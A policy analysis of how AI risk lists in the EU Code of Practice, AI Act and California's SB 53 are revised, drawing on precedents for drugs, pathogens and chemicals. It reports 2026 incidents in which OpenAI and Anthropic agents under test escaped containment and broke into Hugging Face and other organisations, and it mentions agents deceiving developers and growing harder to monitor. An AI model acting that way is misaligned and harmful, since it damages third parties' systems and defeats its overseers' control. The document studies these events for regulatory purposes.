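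Some entries on a list stay current despite rapid growth. "Cyber offence" describes the danger equally well whether a model can work alone for an hour or a week. The tests and capability tiers behind the entry go out of date much faster, but companies can update those without a revision of the Code. The list itself becomes outdated when a different kind of hazard appears, and doubling times don't predict how often that happens.

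### Did the lists cover the intrusions of 2026?

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test, and METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests dating back to April.

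Other developers had incidents too. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen also mentioned Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations in October. The reference to testing organisations would cover the UK institute's own tests.

The Code's loss-of-control entry fits these cases well, because the developers failed to keep their agents within the tests. The cyber entry fits less well, since a company could dispute whether each intrusion was large or sophisticated enough to meet the definition. But signatories must assess the risk of such attacks whether or not a particular incident meets it. Both entries had been in the Code for a year when the attack on Hugging Face began. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission named loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks under its rules when it presented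 its new enforcement team.

California's SB 53 also covers this kind of conduct, since it lists both unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control. But the known damage from the intrusions seems far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. Large developers therefore had to consider the danger in their frameworks but may not have had to report these incidents to the state, unless an agent had deceived its own developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

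Some of the American response did not rely on a list of AI risks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit. The article also cites an Axios report that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection authority, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October.

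### Does the AI Act apply during testing?

A listed risk may come from an activity the law does not cover. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the intrusions happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore treated the intrusions as a test of how far the Act reaches.

Bot Mutiny recounts that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks it would be a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped. A Commission official answered that the AI Office would not enforce the rules during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus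 escaping from a laboratory.

Four members of the European Parliament agree with the lawyers about the gap. They complained that the Act leaves people and companies in Europe at the mercy of "dangerous experiments", according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026). One of them, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the negotiations on the Act, also says that it anticipated loss-of-control incidents of this kind. The two statements are consistent if he means that the Act named the hazard but did not cover the stage at which it first appeared.

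The Commission has a reasonable case, since breaking into another company's systems is hard to describe as mere testing. But the Act's duties fall on those who provide a model on the EU market, and unless the model that escaped was already on sale, its developer could argue that it had not yet provided it. If a court accepted that argument, adding risks to the Code would not help, and Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

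### The EU's response, date by date

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the attack on Hugging Face began |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | The Commission says both companies have briefed it, and presents a larger enforcement team | 20 |
| 2 August | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 22 |
| 10 August | Procedural rules for model evaluations and fines enter into force | 30 |
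| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first information requests | 44 |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control | 90 |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about incidents | 118 |

The powers that began on 2 August include requesting documents, obtaining access to models, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines. Fines for smaller providers are capped at €15 million if that is more than 3% of turnover, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the procedural rules that followed eight days later, including how companies must give the Commission access and when they can respond to its preliminary findings.

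Sources disagree on the date of the AI Office's first requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, whereas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August.

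It is also unclear how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for some AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. It is less clear whether a provider of a general-purpose model could also have ignored one. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen had told Parliament that requests would become mandatory in August.

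Most of the first requests were probably about copyright. According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules and summarise their training data. Developers of some of the most advanced models received separate requests about safety. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one subject was whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. The others, according to Virkkunen, were external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

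Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. But Virkkunen's later account suggests that the Office first asked mainly about general safety practices. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), it did not ask until 6 November how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. Uuk adds that the Office also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

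Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Office was still analysing the replies to the first round and that opening investigations was "also possible". This implies that the questions were not yet a formal investigation, although several news outlets called them an investigation. By early December, there was no public sign of a finding, an order or a fine.

### What caused the delay?

| Possible cause | What happened in 2026 | Delay |
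|---|---|---|
| A risk missing from the list | Both risks had been in the Code for a year | None |
| Powers not yet in force | The AI Office could not compel answers until 2 August | 22 days for Hugging Face |
| Late discovery or disclosure | Some of Anthropic's cases from April became public at the end of July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest cases |
| Too few staff | The AI Office was still hiring when its powers began | Unknown |
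| Disputed scope | Lawyers question whether the Act covers testing | None visible yet, but a court case could take years |

The enforcement powers began on 2 August, only about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Office then took another three weeks to send its first requests, so the timing of the powers had a limited effect on the response. In the spring, though, the lack of powers was an obstacle to anticipating the hazard. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement. Even after the powers began, a developer could face limits from its own government. According to Boursorama, the US government had restricted Mythos's release abroad, and the EU's cybersecurity agency could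 test it only after months of negotiation.

Late disclosure is harder to judge because the Commission's statements differ somewhat. The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official as saying in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported their incidents before they became public. In November, Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but had learned of some cases from the press. Both statements can be true if the companies reported the largest incidents early and others late or not at all.

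Virkkunen also told ECO that companies do not always know what their agents are doing. The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents don't help in such cases, because a company can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The Commission's new tool for whistleblowers could shorten the delay when employees know about an incident and the company keeps quiet, but not when nobody inside the company knows about it.

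In June, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 in that unit. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that the EU then added 38 people to the Office by the end of July. Understaffing might explain part of the 74-day gap between the two rounds of questions, but the companies also needed time to answer the first round.

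These cases were a fairly easy test for the Code, because its drafters had expected AI to cause harm through cyberattacks and loss of control. But a missing entry helped delay the EU's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery, which applies only from December 2026, and could also delay action on companion chatbots.

The AI Office can investigate a subject before anyone lists it as a risk. According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel's special meeting in October also covered recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. The Code has no separate entry for automated AI research. Such a discussion takes weeks rather than years to arrange, but it places no duty on developers.

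### Is the EU enforcing its rules too slowly?

The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had met the first autonomous intrusion with "silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The complaint was only partly fair, since the Commission was already in contact with OpenAI, but outsiders could not know what they were discussing.

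Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted regulators to focus on the few developers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called on the Commission to go beyond information requests and, where necessary, evaluate models, impose fines and remove models from the market. Uuk reports that they also argued the EU must be able to check what companies say about their own tests. To do this, the AI Office would need engineers and access to the models, and hiring more lawyers would not be enough.

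Benifei doubts that the AI Office has the political support, independence and technical staff to act quickly. Enforcing EU law against American companies has already drawn political pressure from the United States. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

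The Commission answers that the Act is working as intended. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the rules suit the situation and that people can feel safe in Europe because of them. The Commission also says several companies have already complied with its requests, but it hasn't named them. Virkkunen defends the order of events by saying that the first actions are always requests for information.

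It is sensible for the AI Office to start with questions, because a fine based on incomplete facts would be easy to challenge in court. The companies could also point to its promise of leniency for signatories in the first year the duties applied, when the July intrusions happened. But neither reason explains why the AI Office took until November to ask how many incidents there had been. If Touzet is right, it has until about February 2027 to show that it will use its stronger powers.

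## Would easier or automatic revision work better?

Faster procedures would probably help regulators add risks, provided that a new entry imposes only light duties at first and lapses unless someone confirms it. Regulators of drugs, pathogens and chemicals already keep hazard lists that they can extend without a new law, sometimes within weeks. They have been much worse at removing entries. The latest removals from the US list of dangerous pathogens took almost five years, although hardly anyone opposed them.

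### The case for letting regulators add risks

People who want faster lists usually start from the "pacing problem", which Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as technology moving faster than governance and regulation. For AI, he proposes soft law, meaning codes, standards and guidelines that need no vote in a legislature. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant admits that soft law is far from perfect but suggests, adapting Churchill's remark about democracy, that it may be the worst form of governance except for all the others.

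The EU's experience suggests that an easy revision procedure doesn't help if nobody starts it, though one case proves little. The Code is soft law, yet its list of systemic risks had not changed a year after publication. By then, Parliament and the Council had added two bans to Article 5 through a bill already under negotiation.

*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) argues for more than faster revision. Under "planned adaptation", rule-makers commit in advance to reconsider a rule from scratch, and they also collect new evidence for that review. Once regulators present a rule as final, agencies and funders have little reason to study whether it works, so the evidence for changing it may never appear. A planned review gives researchers a reason to produce that evidence. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (IRGC, 2018), a conference report, also treats this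 approach as a response to the pacing problem, especially where both the science and public values are unsettled.

Recent work on AI law mostly favours flexible rules, but some papers question whether slow procedures are the main problem. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act should serve first as a framework for learning which measures work. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says the EU's updating mechanisms make the rules somewhat future-proof, but warns that very specific rules can become a trap when technology changes direction.

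*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that authorities may not learn how AI agents behave in real use, because under the AI Act they receive most of their information before a product reaches the market. It adds that more detailed rules can't solve this without staff, money and technical tools. If that is right, faster procedures would not speed up the longest stage, which is gathering evidence.

### The case for leaving the lists to legislatures

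Companies that plan years ahead want to know which rules will apply. Morgan (2014) described how an industry group reacted to a proposal that US rules on storing carbon dioxide underground be revised every eight years: "We need certainty, don't change things on us over time." The group accepted the plan once it learned that existing licences would stay valid unless a major risk emerged.

So the objection was mainly to changes that would affect projects already approved. A similar promise might reduce safety less in AI than in energy, because a storage site operates for decades, whereas developers replace their most advanced models within a year or so. A new entry that applied only to new models would soon cover most frontier models. It would not cover an older model that people kept using, which could matter a lot if that model was the source of the danger.

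A second argument concerns democratic authority. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that the AI Act, which passed through the European Parliament after extensive consultation, has the strongest democratic authorisation of the AI governance frameworks in its sample. It is more critical of how officials have implemented the Act, and reports that American lobbying for deregulation has influenced their priorities. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act's risk levels come from an abstract assessment by the legislature and the Commission. That assessment includes judging which risks to people's rights society should tolerate, and technical expertise alone can't settle that.

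Supporters of legislative control also worry that risks could be removed too easily. An agency that can add harmful manipulation to a list in a month may be able to remove it just as quickly under a new director. British ministers dropped bias from AISI's programme with a single announcement. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups are reluctant to reopen old rules because companies have more resources for the fight.

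But legislatures also weaken lists under pressure, as Parliament and the Council did when they postponed the duties for Annex III. The fear that regulators would delete domains is a reason to make removal harder than addition, but a weaker reason to deny regulators any power to add.

### How much can a legislature hand over?

Article 290 reserves "essential elements" for legislation. In a 2012 case about border guards' powers at sea, the EU's Court of Justice held that these include rules that require political choices, or that interfere with fundamental rights so much that the legislature must be involved.

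On that reading, Parliament and the Council could let the Commission change use cases faster, but probably could not let it ban a practice. It is less clear whether they could let it add a new area heading, because that would extend the law's reach but not its basic purpose. This problem doesn't arise for the Code, which companies accept voluntarily, so the Code is legally the easiest EU list to revise faster.

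In the US, Congress can let an agency extend a list if the law contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has used this test since 1928 and kept it in 2025. State constitutions govern what California, New York and Illinois can delegate to their agencies, and some state courts are stricter. In 2014 New York's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because the health board had made a policy choice that belonged to elected legislators.

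California's SB 53 contains a standard that might satisfy such a court. Its threshold for casualties and damage sets how severe a catastrophe must be, and its three entries describe how a model might contribute to one. The Legislature could keep control of the threshold and let an agency add entries.

Regulators in other fields have tried four designs that could speed up AI risk lists:

| Design | Precedent | Time to add or respond | Removal | AI rule it could change |
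|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary listing | US drug schedules | 30 days' notice | Automatic on expiry, if nobody extends it | SB 53 |
| Review at fixed intervals | US list of dangerous pathogens | Review every 2 years | 58 months in the latest case | The Code |
| Small, frequent updates | EU list of hazardous chemicals | Up to 75 days until consultation ends | No step for it | Annex III |
| Duty to answer warnings | US accident investigations | 90 days for an answer | Possible by petition | Scientific Panel alerts |

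### Temporary listing: fentanyl-related substances

US law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules, of which Schedule I is the strictest. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) normally has to go through formal rulemaking to add a substance, but in an emergency it can place one in Schedule I after 30 days' notice. It must consider the pattern and extent of abuse and the risk to public health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues*. The emergency listing lasts up to two years, or up to three if proceedings to make it permanent are pending. Courts can't review the order directly. The Supreme Court upheld the emergency power in 1991, partly because a defendant can still challenge a listing at trial.

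On 6 February 2018, the DEA used the power on a whole class of chemicals related to the opioid fentanyl. It defined the class, which contains thousands of substances, by chemical structure. Before that, prosecutors had to use a law against drugs similar to those already listed. The Congressional Research Service reports that such cases were slow and expensive, and that each new jury had to evaluate the chemistry, with inconsistent results. The Code's duty to search for unlisted systemic risks may have a similar weakness, because each company decides separately whether a new hazard counts.

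The listing closed this gap quickly, but the expiry date did not force a decision. The DEA appears not to have listed the class permanently because the effects of many of the substances were unknown, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). Congress extended the order ten times, attaching at least two of the extensions to large spending laws, including one in December 2022 described in the Federal Register (2024). The US Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made the listing permanent in July 2025, by which time the two-year emergency measure had lasted almost seven and a half years.

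If SB 53 had a similar provision, California's Office of Emergency Services could temporarily add a hazard to the law's definition of catastrophic risk, for two years. Within a month or two, it could add cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help, whereas an ordinary bill would take about a year. Large developers would have to cover the hazard in their frameworks, and the Legislature could confirm the addition or let it lapse.

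Developers would have to design thresholds and tests for an entry that might expire. The larger risk is that legislators may keep extending a doubtful entry to avoid being blamed if a disaster happened soon after it expired. Allowing only one extension would help, although the Legislature could later repeal that limit.

The drug class resembles an AI risk domain more than most entries on these lists do, because it covers a broad family of substances that nobody has fully studied. But a chemist can test whether a powder belongs to the class, whereas no laboratory test can separate help with a cyberattack from ordinary security work. Even the chemical definition has critics, who argue that it includes inactive substances and misses dangerous opioids with a different structure.

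Expiry can remove an entry simply because nobody made a decision, even if no evidence has shown that the danger is small. Several rival bills included a fast route for removing a substance that turns out to be harmless, but the 2025 law does not, so the DEA would have to use its normal procedure. The law does make it easier for scientists to get permission to study Schedule I drugs, which should help produce the evidence for a removal.

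### Review at fixed intervals: dangerous pathogens

US laboratories need government approval to work with "select agents", a list of pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or crops. A 2002 law requires the agriculture department to review and republish its part of the list every two years, and to revise it in between if necessary.

The latest removals show how little a two-year interval guarantees. The dates come from APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), a rule by the department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service:

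| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2020 | APHIS asks for comments on removing seven agents | – |
| 30 January 2024 | APHIS proposes to remove five of them | 46 months |
| 17 December 2024 | APHIS publishes the final rule (adoption date) | 11 months |
| 16 January 2025 | The removals take effect (application date) | 1 month |

Three of the five agents were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. Of the 69 comments on the proposal, 55 supported removing at least one of these species and only two opposed it. According to Bovine Veterinarian's *USDA proposes updates to registration list and regulations for "select-agent" pathogens*, an earlier review had proposed removing two of the three species, so their full wait was even longer.

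The rule doesn't explain the delay. The first notice appeared as the COVID-19 pandemic was beginning, which may account for some of the delay. APHIS also combined the removals with many other changes to laboratory rules, some of which drew objections, and then adopted the removals without most of those changes. An agency that wants to remove an uncontroversial entry should probably do so in a separate proposal.

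APHIS's reasoning was much better than its timing. One commenter wanted to keep African horse sickness on the list because the virus kills so many horses. APHIS agreed that it is deadly but answered that the list is for agents likely to be used as weapons, and this one spreads only through insects. Vaccines also exist abroad. APHIS applied published criteria to each agent and gave its reasons for removing it, which is how evidence-based removal should work.

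The criteria also include whether listing an agent would obstruct research on the disease. Supporters of removing *Brucella* complained that the restrictions were holding back work on vaccines. A listing in the Code would more likely help research, because it obliges companies to test for the risk and so produces evidence about it.

Other US experience suggests that whether a review is legally binding matters more than how often it is due. McCray and colleagues examined 32 US initiatives to revise old rules and found only five that counted as planned adaptation. Six others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that anyone had kept those promises.

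Air quality was the best example among the five. Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits for six pollutants every five years. The agency missed the deadlines and began several reviews only after lawsuits, but it completed reviews for all six pollutants. It then tightened some limits and relaxed others. Research showed that the smallest particles of soot and dust were the most harmful, so the agency changed which particles it measured as well as how much it allowed.

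The Commission promised in a Q&A to review the Code at least every two years, so this commitment is closer to the six promises than to the air-quality law. Parliament and the Council could put the deadline into Article 56. They could also require the AI Office to republish the list of systemic risks at each review, with reasons for every entry it keeps, adds or removes.

The main expense would be staff time, and a duty to review would achieve little without a budget. Reviews of US nutrition standards, another of the five programmes, became irregular after core funding ended in 1995. Companies and officials might also use the next review as an excuse to wait, so the AI Office would still need a duty to act between reviews, like the one in the pathogen law.

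Reviewers of the pathogen list can take one organism at a time, because removing *Brucella* doesn't change what the anthrax entry covers. But the Code's entries for loss of control and cyber offence overlap, as the AI intrusions of 2026 showed. Reviewers who removed one would also have to decide how much of the danger the other still covered.

### Small, frequent updates: hazardous chemicals

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) keeps a candidate list of substances of very high concern, such as chemicals that cause cancer. ECHA's *Identification of Substances of Very High Concern* (2023) sets out how a substance gets onto it:

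1. A member state submits a dossier on the substance, or ECHA prepares one at the Commission's request.
2. ECHA publishes the dossier within 30 days and collects comments for 45 days.
3. If no comment casts doubt on whether the substance qualifies, ECHA adds it to the list.
4. Otherwise, a committee of member states decides by unanimous agreement. If its members disagree, the Commission decides.

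The consultation therefore ends no more than 75 days after ECHA receives the final dossier. The agency usually updates the list twice a year, according to REACHReady's *SVHC Resource*, and adds only a few entries at a time. It added three in June 2025, bringing the total to 250 (AIHA, *Additions to ECHA Hazardous Chemicals List Bring Total to 250 Entries*, 2025). It added two more in February 2026, when the total reached 253 (Manufacturing Chemist, *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to list of substances*, 2026).

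The procedure alone does not explain this steady pace, because two authorities with similar consultation periods can work at very different speeds. The UK has kept its own version of the list since leaving the EU. An undated REACHReady page records no additions to it as of when the page was written. The Chemical Industries Association (2026) reported that the British regulator then added 15 substances or groups at once on 15 June 2026, after a six-week consultation.

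ECHA can use a simple procedure because listing a substance has moderate consequences. Suppliers must tell customers about the substance and manage its risks. The heavier requirement, authorisation for any use, applies only if the EU later moves the substance to a second list.

Annex III has no such first stage. A use is either listed, and subject to all the high-risk duties, or not listed. Parliament and the Council could create a candidate list below Annex III and let member states propose uses for it. Providers of a candidate system would have to register it, describe who uses it and report complaints. The Commission would still need a delegated act to impose the full high-risk duties.

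Debt collection would be a good first candidate, because the Commission has already said it needs more data on the practice. Listing it as a candidate would make providers supply some of that data, so the Commission would no longer have to rely on news reports and voluntary submissions.

The cost per company would be small, but the list could become long, and small firms would struggle to keep up with it. Some customers might also avoid a candidate as if it were already high-risk, although the Commission had not yet shown that it was dangerous.

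ECHA's staff check the identity of a substance before they publish a dossier, but an AI use case depends on the provider's stated purpose, which the provider can rewrite without changing the software. The shortcut for unopposed entries would also rarely apply, because almost any proposed use case would attract serious objections from the companies selling it. The Commission would therefore decide most cases, and the process would take longer than it does for chemicals.

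ECHA's procedure describes no way to remove a substance from the list. A candidate list for AI should include a rule for removing entries from the start. For example, each entry could lapse after four years unless the Commission had moved it to Annex III or published evidence for keeping it.

### A duty to answer warnings: accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country but can't change the rules itself, so it sends recommendations to the authorities that can. Under Title 49 of the US Code, the transportation secretary must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any part of it.

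This seems to work well. McCray and colleagues cite a count showing that the authorities had implemented over 80% of more than 10,000 recommendations. The figure doesn't show how many the authorities would have adopted without the duty to answer, and the NTSB may avoid making recommendations it expects them to reject. But it is far better than the record of the general review programmes in the same survey.

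The Board's independence probably matters as much as the deadline. The Board was once part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the aviation regulator. After cargo doors failed on some DC-10 aircraft in 1974, critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the Board's recommendations about the doors. Congress then made the Board independent. In all five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule.

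The EU's Scientific Panel could play a similar role. Article 90 of the AI Act already lets it send the AI Office a qualified alert about a dangerous model, and Parliament and the Council could extend the article to cover kinds of hazard. They could also require the AI Office to respond publicly to each alert within 90 days, saying whether it would open a revision of the Code and why.

Such a rule would have made only a modest difference in 2026. If the Panel had sent an alert on 31 July, when the Commission said that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed it, the AI Office would have had to answer by 29 October, only eight days before it asked the companies how many incidents there had been. The rule would help more with a hazard that had attracted less attention, because the AI Office could not leave the warning unanswered.

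Each answer would take up time in the AI Office's small safety unit, so the Panel would have to choose its warnings carefully. The comparison with aviation is also limited, because a plane crash happens at a known time and leaves wreckage that investigators can examine, whereas some of the AI intrusions of 2026 went unnoticed or undisclosed for months. The Panel has no investigators of its own to send to a company's data centre.

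Investigations usually start with harm, so they will rarely produce a reason to delete an entry. Petitions could provide one. Since 1946, US law has let interested groups ask a federal agency to amend a rule, and the agency must explain any refusal to consider the request. Under a similar right in the EU, a company could submit evidence that an entry in the Code was obsolete, and a civil society group could respond to it.

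A duty to explain doesn't ensure that anything changes, though. In 2002 the White House budget office reported that the public had named 71 federal rules in need of adjustment. Agencies had to defend 23 of them in writing. By 2004 the office had apparently abandoned the exercise.

### Combining the designs in the Code

Companies might agree more readily to a limited, temporary duty than to the emergency updates that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter proposed. It could work as follows:

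1. The Scientific Panel warns the AI Office about a hazard that is not on the list.
2. The AI Office publishes an answer within 90 days. If it accepts the warning, it makes the hazard a provisional entry for 18 months.
3. Signatories test new models for the hazard and report the results, but they don't yet have to set risk tiers.
4. A revision of the Code turns the provisional entry into a full one, or it lapses. The AI Office publishes the evidence in both cases.

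A provisional entry could apply about three months after the warning, compared with 5 to 16 months for a revision that starts without one. The 18 months would be just long enough for a revision that took the full 16. For automated AI research, the companies' reports would show how much models had sped up work inside their laboratories, and a decision on a full entry would need that evidence.

This arrangement would work fairly well for removing provisional entries, because they would lapse by default and the test results would be public. It would not help with the four risks already on the list. For those, the Code would need published criteria for removal, similar to those APHIS applied to horse sickness and *Brucella*. For example, a risk could be removed once several generations of models had shown no meaningful ability to contribute to the harm, even with their safeguards switched off.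 Few entries would meet that standard soon, given how quickly capabilities are growing.

The AI Office could ask companies to accept provisional entries when they next sign a version of the Code. A company might refuse because testing for a hazard could be commercially awkward, and competitors outside the Code would not have to do it. Parliament and the Council could remove that advantage only by writing the provisional duty into the Act, so that it applied to every provider of a model with systemic risk.
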